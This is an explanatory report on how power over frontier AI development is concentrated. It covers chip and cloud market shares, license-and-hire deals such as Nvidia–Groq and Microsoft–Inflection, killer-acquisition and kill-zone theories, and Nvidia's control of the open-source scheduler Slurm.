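# Concentration of power in frontier AI: acquisitions, competition for researchers, and independent research

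## What does it mean for power over AI development to be concentrated?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do nearly all of that work. In the United States they are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI). In China, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the strongest. These frontier developers depend on an even smaller set of suppliers for their chips. Power over AI development is concentrated to the extent that a handful of organizations can decide which systems to build, on what terms other people may use or examine them, and who has the means to try something different. Market share is only a rough guide to this power, which also depends on how much others need a firm's product and how easily they can switch to a substitute.

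People who consider this concentration dangerous argue that consolidation leaves fewer experts who work independently of the large developers. As a result, researchers try fewer approaches and outside checks on the developers get weaker, and both effects make a serious failure or an abuse of power more likely. Any step in this argument could be false even if the one before it is true. There is also a case that concentration reduces the danger, because large firms pay for work that nobody else could afford, and a government may find five developers easier to supervise than fifty.

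### The layers of the industry

*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides the industry into hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) and applications. To analyze who controls development, it helps to add programming tools and to treat applications mainly as a means of distribution.

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its parameters or weights, through an enormous amount of repeated arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that can do thousands of these calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the GPUs that AI developers use but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute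 for Human-Centered AI. Memory chips come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary widely, mostly because they measure different markets. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a bank's estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-center GPUs in early 2024. Stanford HAI finds that Nvidia chips supply over 60% of all AI compute (the chips and computing time needed to train and run models). That total includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are not GPUs. Part of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software platform for programming its GPUs. CUDA has become the industry standard, so customers who move to a rival such as AMD face high switching costs.

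The next layer is cloud computing, in which companies rent out data centers full of chips. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have nearly three-quarters of the general cloud market and make it expensive for customers to leave, for instance by charging them to move their data out. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

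OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, so ownership figures don't show how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, a bit over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute is probably not going to the top developers, though it says their share could rise a lot within a few years.

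Gambacorta and Shreeti count over 300 foundation models but find that only a handful of firms dominate the market. Besides the companies already named, Mistral in France and Moonshot and Z.ai in China build large models.

Developer tools include programming libraries and the sites where people store, compare and share models and data. Hugging Face runs the best-known such site. It has more than 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

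Distribution is how a model reaches its users, through chatbots, search engines, phones and office software. Google and Microsoft can add a model to Gmail or Microsoft Office and reach people who never looked for one, while a start-up has to persuade each of those people to switch.

### How one firm comes to hold several layers

Google is the clearest example. It designs its own AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates provide around three-quarters of its compute. It also runs one of the three big clouds, trains its Gemini models on data that include content from its own platforms, and distributes them through products that people already use. Gambacorta and Shreeti call this a "cloud-model-data loop", in which control of computing and data helps a firm build better models, and people who use those models produce more data for the next ones.

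This breadth is fairly new. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, used a language model to classify the business descriptions in the annual filings of the largest US-listed AI firms. The average firm was active in two of the industry's five layers in the early 2000s and is now active in three or four. However, TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML remain specialists, and OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell few chips or cloud services.

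A firm can enter a new layer by building its own product, as Google did with chips, by buying another company, or by investing in one and attaching conditions. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, which would give the main chip supplier ownership of a central platform for developers. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, and Amazon invested in Anthropic on the condition that Anthropic use Amazon's cloud.

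Conditions like these can loosen. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects over 13,000 public documents about ties between AI organizations. Coverage from April 2026 in that collection describes the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership as no longer exclusive. OpenAI now sells its models through Google's cloud too. Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI therefore looks weaker than accounts from 2024 and 2025 suggest, although OpenAI still has to rent its computing from other companies.

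Economists do not consider it inherently bad for a firm to operate in several layers. Korinek and Vipra point out that an integrated firm avoids paying a profit margin at every stage, which can lower prices, and is not exposed to a supplier raising prices once the firm depends on it. But they worry that such a firm can deny its rivals an essential input or offer it on worse terms.

### What "open" and "independent" mean

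Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and redistribute under its license. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if its developer keeps the data and training code secret, as most now do. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, modify it and study its internal workings, but they can't rebuild it from scratch without the data and code. Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers through a programming interface (an API). The developer sets the terms and can change or withdraw the model. Of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025, developers released 45 through an API, the most common form of release, followed by open weights without restrictions.

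"Independent" is ambiguous too, and people who argue about independent research may mean different things by it. Independence of employer means that no frontier developer pays the researcher's salary. Independence of funding means that no frontier developer supports the research with grants or free computing time. Independence of access means that the researcher can study the relevant models without a developer's permission.

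Researchers can be independent of AI companies in their employment, their funding, or their access to models, and one kind of independence doesn't guarantee the others. A university professor with an OpenAI grant is independent by employer but not by funding. A publicly funded team that tests a closed model through an ordinary paid account is independent by employer and by funding, but OpenAI or Anthropic could close the account at any time. Full independence requires all three, so it is possible only when studying models with open weights.

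### Why the economics favor few firms

Korinek and Vipra start with the cost of training a foundation model, a large fixed cost that the developer pays once, before serving any customers. Adapting the model to a particular use is a much smaller fixed cost, and answering each request costs little by comparison. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, which comes to $130 per user if spread over one million users and $1.30 if spread over 100 million. The firm with more users can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model (economies of scale). Because one model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, the firm can also spread the same cost over many markets (economies of scope).

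High fixed costs limit how many firms can survive. Suppose customers pay a total of *M* per year beyond what it costs to serve them, and staying competitive costs each developer *F* per year. At most *M/F* firms can break even. If *F* triples while *M* only doubles, a market with room for six developers has room for four. The tripling is realistic. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year over some fifteen years, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether revenue or costs would grow faster, and this remains the main reason the fixed-cost argument alone does not settle how many developers can survive.

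Some of the inputs are scarce even for a company with plenty of money. Chips are scarce because new factories are expensive and need highly specialized equipment, and a new company has to compete for them with very large buyers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would make $770 billion of capital investments this year. Skilled staff are scarce because the expertise takes years to acquire. Researchers also prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a new company often has to hire from the leaders and pay extra for it. The same competition draws researchers out of universities. Data is a lesser constraint, but it is getting harder to collect as publishers block the programs that gather text from their websites.

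The AI market could "tip", leaving one or two winners, as happened with many online platforms. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same forces at work in AI, including economies of scale and users who stick with what they know. Network effects are weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. But unlike the platforms, a developer with better AI models can use them to build the next generation faster, and its lead will grow unless further progress becomes hard quickly enough.

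Yet the market did not tip in the first years. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the clear leader. By November 2024, sixteen developers had a model that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place in a leading ranking within seventeen months of its founding. Entering this market takes an enormous amount of money, but some people have enough to do it. The market could still become concentrated. Frost and colleagues cite research on earlier innovative industries in which many firms left after a period of intense competition and a few remained.

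### How concentrated the industry is now

The AI Index lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, academic institutions produced one, companies and universities jointly produced five, and other organizations produced two. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together about 44% of the total.

These numbers come from a database that Epoch AI's staff curate by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. A university model that few people noticed would not be in it. Each model also counts once, however many people use it, so a developer that releases many variants will look more dominant than one that releases a single excellent model. Anthropic has only seven entries for 2025, fewer than Alibaba, but *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that it had the top-ranked model in the world in March 2026.

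Sales, by contrast, have become less concentrated over time. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for access to language models, puts the score at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within eighteen months. The paper classes the latest score as "moderately concentrated", but the 2023 US merger guidelines class markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the four largest firms still have 81% of sales.

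The sale of models has become more competitive since 2023, while ownership of the compute they depend on has become more concentrated, at least since 2024. Cen and colleagues studied business ties instead of sales and found that a tenth of the companies account for 80% of the ties, with the greatest inequality in computing hardware, followed by models. They conclude that concentration is rising. Inequality has grown on their measures, but the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same Herfindahl-Hirschman score has also drifted upward, which suggests that more companies are forming ties while the most connected ones add them faster. Their method counts a small partnership the same as a huge chip order, and their search began from 36 model developers, which may make those developers look more central than they are.

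None of these measures captures open-weight models well, because a free download produces no sale. This is a large omission, since the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. According to Lynch, US and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025, and the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, and no company can take it back, but they would still need chips, staff and money to train its successor.

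## How do large firms absorb start-ups, with and without buying them?

Outside the large firms, start-ups with wealthy investors are the most likely to bring together the chips, staff and money for a new AI model. A large firm can absorb what a start-up has built by buying the company, or by licensing its technology and hiring its key people. It can also take a minority stake in a start-up that depends on the large firm's chips or cloud services. The type of deal affects who gets the money, what remains of the start-up, and whether competition authorities hear about the deal in advance.

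### Buying the whole company

In a full acquisition, the buyer pays the start-up's shareholders for their shares. Founders, employees and outside investors normally receive the same price per share, although investors often have a contractual right to get their money back first. The buyer then owns the whole company, including its patents, products and customer contracts, and most of the staff come with it.

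A large enough acquisition triggers merger review, in which competition authorities examine the deal and may block it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the companies to notify the government and wait before completing the deal. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites research showing that significant merger investigations now take nearly a year on average. A deal can also fail after a long wait. Penguin Random House agreed to buy a rival publisher for $2.2 billion in 2020, but a court blocked the deal about two years later, and Penguin Random House had to pay a $200 million breakup fee. Nvidia is still waiting to complete its purchase of Hugging Face.

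Most purchases of start-ups are too small to trigger merger review. The European Union's thresholds depend on turnover, and a start-up still developing its product may have almost none. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, cites research by SOMO, a Dutch organization that studies multinational companies. SOMO found that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together bought a start-up every eleven days on average between 2019 and 2025, and that authorities investigated only 4% of the purchases.

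Outright purchases have nonetheless become rarer. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) counts 39 acquisitions by Google in 2014 and three in 2024. Google shifted toward investments over that period. Meta made no acquisitions in 2024. These numbers are weak evidence that large firms now absorb fewer start-ups, because a count of acquisitions leaves out the other two kinds of deal.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

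In a license-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Haekens calls this a "reverse acquihire" and Hutchinson a "pracquisition". In an ordinary acquihire, the firm buys the whole start-up, mainly to obtain its engineers. Acquihires were common in Silicon Valley in the 2010s, partly because everyone with shares got paid and the founders kept the goodwill of investors they might need again.

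In a license-and-hire deal, the large firm first offers jobs to the start-up's founders and best engineers. Many of these start-ups are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the employees are free to accept. The large firm also pays to license the start-up's technology. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up may license the same technology to others. The start-up uses the fee to pay its investors and sometimes its remaining employees. It continues to exist as a company, with whatever products and staff it has left.

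Hutchinson argues that a large firm that mainly wants a start-up's people pays a license fee mainly to prevent lawsuits. Investors who watched the whole team leave and received nothing could accuse the founders and directors of betraying them. The fee compensates those investors and lets the board present the deal as an ordinary sale of technology. Microsoft paid Inflection AI about $620 million for a license and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the mass hiring. After Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, people who worked on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that they did not know what Google would do with the technology.

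The largest of these deals involves Groq, a start-up that competed with Nvidia on a small scale by designing chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* also names Sunny Madra among those hired. Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, gives the reported price as $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives it as $17 billion. Even the lower figure is more than Nvidia agreed to pay for all of Hugging Face. Groq kept and still runs its cloud business.

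Nvidia did not buy Groq, so the deal did not go through merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that review under US antitrust law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. On paper, Nvidia licensed some technology and hired some people, both normal business decisions. The Justice Department is now investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs, and it can point out that Groq still exists and may license its designs to anyone. But Stanciuc notes that a company could do both and still be unable to compete as it did before. Another chip company that licensed Groq's designs would get them without the executives who led their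 development.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection avoided advance review in the United States because of its form. European authorities have looked more at the substance of such deals. The European Commission concluded that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for foundation models and chatbots, so the deal counted as a merger. The German authority called it a "de facto takeover". Neither carried out an in-depth review, because Inflection's business was too small to meet their thresholds.

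The best-known deals differ widely in what they left of the start-ups. Most of the details below come from Haekens, and those on Groq come from Riley and Reuters.

| Start-up | Large firm and date | Reported payment | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and almost all employees | Two employees at first; now mainly licenses its technology |
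| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $25 million in license fees; at least $330 million in all by another account | Co-founders and two-thirds of employees | Four employees by August 2025 |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 of 130 employees | An employee-owned chatbot company |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14 billion for a 49% stake | Chief executive and a few top researchers | An operating company, which cut 200 jobs the next month |
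| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Founders and core technical team | About 250 employees, whom another start-up took on |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder and several other executives | The cloud business |

Investors' returns from these deals have varied widely. Inflection's early investors received 1.5 times their money and its later ones 1.1 times, according to figures that Hutchinson cites, although they had hoped for a company worth $1 trillion. Adept's investors roughly broke even, and Character.AI's received about 2.5 times their money.

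Employees who stay behind are in an even weaker position. They may have accepted a lower salary in exchange for shares, which lose much of their value when the founders leave. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, an investor's account of the Windsurf deal, describes most of the staff as stranded at a company without leaders. Recent employees got nothing until Cognition, a start-up that makes an AI coding agent, bought the rest of the company days later.

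In its deal with Scale AI, Meta hired the chief executive, as in a license-and-hire deal, but also bought almost half of the company, at a price that valued Scale AI at about $29 billion. Hutchinson considers this friendlier to the other investors, because Meta also loses money if Scale AI declines.

### Taking a minority stake

When a large firm invests in a start-up, it usually buys newly issued shares, so the money goes to the start-up and not to its existing owners. Nobody changes employer, and the start-up keeps its own management and research plans. The investor gains influence as well as a share of any profits. It may write conditions into the deal, as Amazon did when it required Anthropic to use Amazon's cloud. Even without such conditions, a start-up has good reason not to upset a shareholder that also supplies its chips.

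Under the EU's merger rules, acquiring a stake counts as a merger only if it confers control. US law can require a company to report a large purchase of voting shares even if it gains no control, but the company can often avoid this by taking non-voting shares.

Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, shows how a start-up can take investment from a chipmaker and also add to demand for its chips. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in 2024. Riley reports that Nvidia has invested $800 million in total. Reflection has agreed to rent Nvidia systems from SpaceX for $150 million a month until 2029, a contract worth up to $6.3 billion. Nvidia's investment would cover a little over five months of that rent. *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026) describes a further order for capacity on Nvidia's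 newest chips.

This arrangement is looser than a stake that comes with a purchase requirement. Reflection pays SpaceX and Nebius, which buy from Nvidia, and it might well have chosen Nvidia chips anyway, as most developers do. But if Reflection grows, Nvidia benefits both as a shareholder and from demand for its chips. Reflection also rents much of its computing from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, another frontier developer. Reflection therefore has limited independence from Nvidia and from its own competitors, even though nobody has bought it.

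A minority stake can also come before a fuller takeover. Nvidia had already invested in Enfabrica, a networking-chip start-up, when it spent over $900 million in September 2025 to license the start-up's technology and hire its chief executive and other key employees.

Reflection AI may be the next start-up to be absorbed. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company, to increase its stake (possibly while supplying more chips and computing power), or to license the technology and hire the staff. It added that a license-and-hire deal would probably avoid a lengthy review. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) described the talks as early, and Riley wrote that an agreement could come within weeks or not at all. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) still described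 the companies as in talks on October 28, and no outcome appears to have been made public by early December.

The form of the deal could affect the future of Reflection's open-weight models. Earlier that month, Reflection had released its first, Beam, which it hopes will compete with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi. A bigger investment would leave Reflection free to train a successor under its own management. After a license-and-hire deal, it would probably lack the people to do so. If Nvidia bought the company, Beam's future would depend on what Nvidia wanted from it. Nvidia has a reason to continue releasing such models, since people who run them need chips. In all of these cases, anyone who has downloaded Beam could keep using it.

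### What happened to the start-ups and their products

The Federation of American Scientists writes that license-and-hire deals often end up "hollowing out the remaining company". The record so far supports this for start-ups that trained their own large models. Inflection now mainly licenses technology to other companies. Adept was down to four employees about a year after its deal. Character.AI still runs its chatbot but no longer trains its own models. Each had been trying to build advanced AI on its own, but after the deals none was a serious competitor to the firm that hired its founders.

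The three start-ups might not have survived as competitors even if the large firms had left them alone. Character.AI stopped training models because it could not afford to continue, and the cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply since. Haekens accepts that an acquihire does not harm competition if the start-up would otherwise have closed. Nobody has shown how many of these start-ups would have closed.

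A start-up's products are more likely to survive if they don't require a new frontier model every year. Cognition was able to buy Windsurf's coding product because Google had taken only a license. Groq's cloud service is still running.

Broader data are hard to interpret. SOMO found that nearly 67% of the companies in its research on acquisitions by large technology firms had shut down their websites. Some of their products may have disappeared, but others may now be features of a Google or Microsoft product, and some teams may be continuing the same research with a much bigger budget. Haekens notes that data on how many projects are discontinued are hard to obtain. For AI, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly case histories like those above, and the statistical studies come from other industries.

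### Killer acquisitions

The best-known of those studies is *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma. In a killer acquisition, a company buys a competitor's unfinished product to stop its development.

An example with invented numbers shows how buying a start-up and dropping its project can be profitable. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a drug. A start-up could finish a competing drug for $15 million and earn $40 million from it, for a gain of $25 million. Competition would cut the established company's earnings to $40 million. If the established company bought the start-up, selling both drugs might bring in only $110 million, because most patients who would take the new drug would otherwise have taken the old one. The company would drop the project, since finishing it would cost $15 million and add only $10 million in earnings.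 It would still be willing to pay up to $60 million for the start-up, the amount it would lose to competition. Both companies gain from a sale at any price between $25 million and $60 million, while patients lose the new drug and the lower prices that competition would have brought.

To see whether this happens, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's existing drugs to those that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping ones, especially when they faced little competition. The researchers estimated that 5% to 7% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, a figure that Haekens also cites, and called this estimate conservative. These deals were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies had to notify the US authorities, which suggests that some buyers wanted to avoid attention.

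By this estimate, more than nine in ten acquisitions were therefore not killer acquisitions, even in an industry that suits the theory well. A drug can have a market almost to itself while its patent lasts, but a company that sells AI models has several strong competitors. If it bought a start-up only to shut down the start-up's product, it would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit, so the theory fits Microsoft and Inflection poorly. It fits Nvidia and Groq better, because Nvidia dominates its market and Groq sold an alternative. That does not show that Nvidia wanted to suppress Groq's technology, and $17 billion would be a lot to pay for designs it never meant to use. But even if Nvidia develops the designs further, customers who hoped for a competing supplier will be buying from Nvidia.

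A start-up's product can also disappear when the buyer had no wish to destroy it. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) gives the example of Drop.io, a file-sharing service that Facebook bought in 2010. Facebook promptly closed the service and gave Drop.io's chief executive a new job. The paper models two large firms that compete with each other and a start-up in an unrelated market, so neither firm has reason to fear the start-up's product. A deal can still be wasteful, because each firm may want the team partly to keep it from the other. Suppose a team would create $10 million of value at its own start-up and only $6 million at a large firm, but the large firm would lose $7 million if its competitor hired the team. The large firm would then pay up to $13 million, and the team would move to where it creates less value. The paper calls this talent hoarding. Talent hoarding may describe AI deals better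 than killer acquisitions do, since the firms seem to want the people more than the products. However, the result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often talent hoarding happens in AI.

### The kill zone

Acquisitions might also prevent start-ups from getting funded. Venture capitalists see little point in investing in a "kill zone" around the largest technology companies. The economists Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales offered an explanation in *Kill Zone* (2020). A new social network or similar platform depends on enthusiasts who take the trouble to switch to it early. If they expect the dominant platform to buy the newcomer and add its best features to a product they already use, they may as well wait. The newcomer then attracts fewer users and is worth less, even to the firm that might buy it. Investors foresee this and put their money elsewhere.

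Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales also found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google. But they had few such acquisitions to study, and the acquisitions may not have caused the decline. Large firms may tend to buy when interest in a technology is at its peak, in which case investment would have fallen anyway.

The kill zone theory relies on network effects, which are weak for AI models, and on people finding it hard to switch. A software company can try a new AI model without persuading its customers to move. Investors are also still funding the field. Reflection raised money at a valuation of $25 billion months before it released its first open-weight model. There could still be a kill zone in particular areas, such as writing assistants that compete with features of Microsoft Office, because start-ups that never found funding do not appear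 in the data.

### Start-ups that exist because someone may buy them

The main argument in favor of buyouts is that the prospect of being bought attracts funding to start-ups that would not otherwise exist. In *Entry for Buyout* (1988), the economist Eric Rasmusen described companies that enter a market in order to be bought. Few start-ups become large independent companies, so investors also count on the chance of selling to a large firm.

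Suppose a start-up needs $100 million. It has a 5% chance of growing into an independent company worth $1 billion, and a 20% chance of ending up worth $100 million by itself but $400 million to a large firm. Otherwise it fails. If large firms are not allowed to buy it, investors would get back $70 million on average, so they will refuse. If a sale is possible, they would get back $130 million on average, and the start-up gets its money. A ban on buyouts would therefore also remove the 5% chance of a new independent competitor.

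License-and-hire deals weaken this argument because they may give investors much less than a purchase would. If investors got back only 1.1 times their investment from the large firm's payment, as Inflection's later investors did, the expected total in this example would fall to $72 million and the start-up would go unfunded. If they got back 2.5 times their investment, as Character.AI's investors did, they would just break even. Later investors are the most exposed because they pay the highest price for their shares, and a developer of large models needs their money. Haekens warns that frequent deals of this kind could undermine venture capital. Hutchinson expects investors to negotiate better terms, such as the right to veto such a deal or to hold an auction for the company first.

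License-and-hire deals may encourage more researchers to found start-ups, because the prospect of a well-paid return makes it less risky to leave a large firm and try something different. Noam Shazeer, for example, left Google to co-found Character.AI, partly because Google was moving too slowly, and returned through a license-and-hire deal in 2024. These deals may also make investors less willing to fund start-ups, and there is no good estimate of which effect is larger in AI.

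Even if buyouts do increase the number of start-ups, those start-ups may not try a wider range of ideas. *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?* (Esmée Dijk, José Moraga-González and Evgenia Motchenkova, 2024) presents a model in which a start-up divides its effort between a project that threatens an established firm and one that does not. The start-up adjusts that division to get a higher price from the firm, which can make its research more or less beneficial to society, depending on the market. An AI start-up that hopes to sell to Google or Nvidia has a similar reason to work on something those companies would pay for, and less reason to pursue a method that neither wants.

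## How can a company steer open-source software that anyone may copy?

Since late 2025, large AI firms have agreed to buy several companies whose main product is free and open source. Anyone may copy the code, and users who dislike the new owner can start a fork, a separately maintained copy of the project. It is therefore not obvious what the buyer controls or why its rivals should mind.

An open-source license protects users by letting them keep using any version released under it on the same terms. Some licenses also restrict later versions. Slurm, which schedules work on many of the world's supercomputers, uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), so anyone who distributes a modified copy must provide its source code under the same terms. Permissive licenses, such as the MIT license, let a company build a closed product from the code. But neither kind of license requires anyone to fix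 a bug, add a feature or support a new chip. Software for fast-changing hardware soon becomes less useful without that work, so whoever pays for it has influence over everyone who relies on the software.

### Slurm and its new owner

Slurm assigns jobs to machines in a large cluster and sets when they run. Poor scheduling leaves expensive chips idle. A researcher might ask for 64 GPUs for twelve hours. Slurm queues the job, ranks it against others under the computing center's rules, and waits until enough machines are free, preferably ones close together in the network. It then starts the job and tracks it.

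SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, estimates that about 60% of supercomputers use it. Cherney and Nellis of Reuters report that these supercomputers include government machines that help forecast the weather and develop nuclear weapons. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training, while OpenAI uses a different method based on Google's technology.

Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025. In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep developing and distributing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software" and to keep supporting SchedMD's hundreds of customers. SchedMD's chief executive, Danny Auble (2025), repeated the pledge to users the same day. But the pledge sets no deadline for supporting a competitor's new chip, and it doesn't commit Nvidia to making every future feature open source.

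In April 2026 Cherney and Nellis reported that five people in AI and supercomputing feared Nvidia would subtly favor itself, for instance by updating Slurm for its own chips first. All five had used or developed systems with non-Nvidia hardware, which gave them both firsthand experience and a reason to worry. Several other experts had no immediate concern but were watching closely. Some users hoped Nvidia's money would bring long-awaited improvements.

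### How an owner can influence an open project

Nvidia acquired SchedMD and now employs the people who know Slurm's code best. SchedMD had 40 employees, according to heise's *Nvidia acquires open-source provider SchedMD*, and earned its money from engineering and maintenance support, which Nvidia now sells.

Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in an April 14, 2026 letter to the secretaries of energy and defense that Nvidia controls the expert help customers need to run Slurm efficiently on other companies' chips (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter cites a US Air Force intelligence squadron whose market research found one company, SchedMD, that could provide the support it needed. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, planned in 2024 to use Slurm on a future supercomputer and buy maintenance directly from SchedMD. Both could copy the code, but they would still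 need engineers who can repair it at short notice.

Slurm is still free under the GPL, so Warren overstates the case when she writes that the purchase turned free software into a proprietary Nvidia product. Her more useful question is whether the two departments have legally binding commitments that Slurm will stay open source and neutral between hardware makers. Unlike a promise in a press release, a contract would give the departments a legal remedy if Nvidia broke those commitments.

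The owner also sets the roadmap, the plan for what the maintainers will build next. In *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*, Jacobsen (2026) explains that the team designs major projects with "key customers", and Nvidia can now influence which customers those are. Outsiders may submit changes, but the maintainers decide which ones enter the official version. An owner could also reserve some new features for a paid product that works alongside the free one.

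Delay may be the hardest kind of favoritism to prove, because the maintainers could have an innocent reason for each delay, such as a shortage of test machines. Slurm uses different plugins to detect GPUs from different makers. Administrators can list a new chip by hand while they wait for a plugin, so a delay makes the chip harder to install and manage but not necessarily unusable. Slurm has a major release every six months, so a feature that narrowly misses one may have to wait that long for the next. AMD could write the support itself, but to have it ready on launch day it might have to show details of an unreleased chip to employees of its main competitor.

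A company can also steer a project by controlling its name. Astral makes uv, a tool for managing Python packages, and controls the name "uv" on PyPI, the public registry for Python software run by the nonprofit Python Software Foundation. The usual command to install uv downloads the version Astral uploaded there. A fork would need a different name, and existing scripts and tutorials would still use the original. A company that owns a whole registry has more power because it can set rules for every project in it. Nvidia will have this power over many AI models if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

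The cost of maintaining a fork determines how much an owner can favor its own products before users leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good fork of Slurm would need ten engineers at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year, and that Nvidia's favoritism costs each of 200 computing centers $30,000 a year. Together the centers lose $6 million a year, twice the cost of the fork, but no center would spend $3 million to save $30,000. They would have to split the cost, or persuade a company with more at stake, such as AMD, to pay most of it.

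A fork can keep copying improvements from the original as long as those remain open source. But as the two versions diverge, each change takes more work to copy. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise software) should reduce that work. They help less with trust, since a weapons laboratory needs to know who will provide support when its scheduler fails.

### What Nvidia did with Bright Computing and Run:ai

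People who worry about Slurm often mention Bright Computing, a maker of software for setting up and managing clusters, which Nvidia bought in 2022. AI industry sources told Cherney and Nellis that the software was optimized for Nvidia's hardware, so people with other chips lost performance unless they did extra work. Nvidia dismissed the complaint and said the software supports "nearly any CPU or GPU-accelerated cluster". Both accounts could be accurate, because a program can run on every chip and still run best on one company's.

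The price of Bright's software also changed. Daninger, an executive at the Nvidia partner Nor-Tech, recalled in CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator* that a license had typically cost hundreds of dollars a year for each node, or machine in the cluster. Nvidia later sold the successor, Base Command Manager, only as part of a software suite that cost $4,500 a year for each GPU, or $36,000 a year for a machine with eight GPUs. The two prices aren't directly comparable because the suite included other software and support, but customers who wanted only the cluster manager had to pay for the whole suite.

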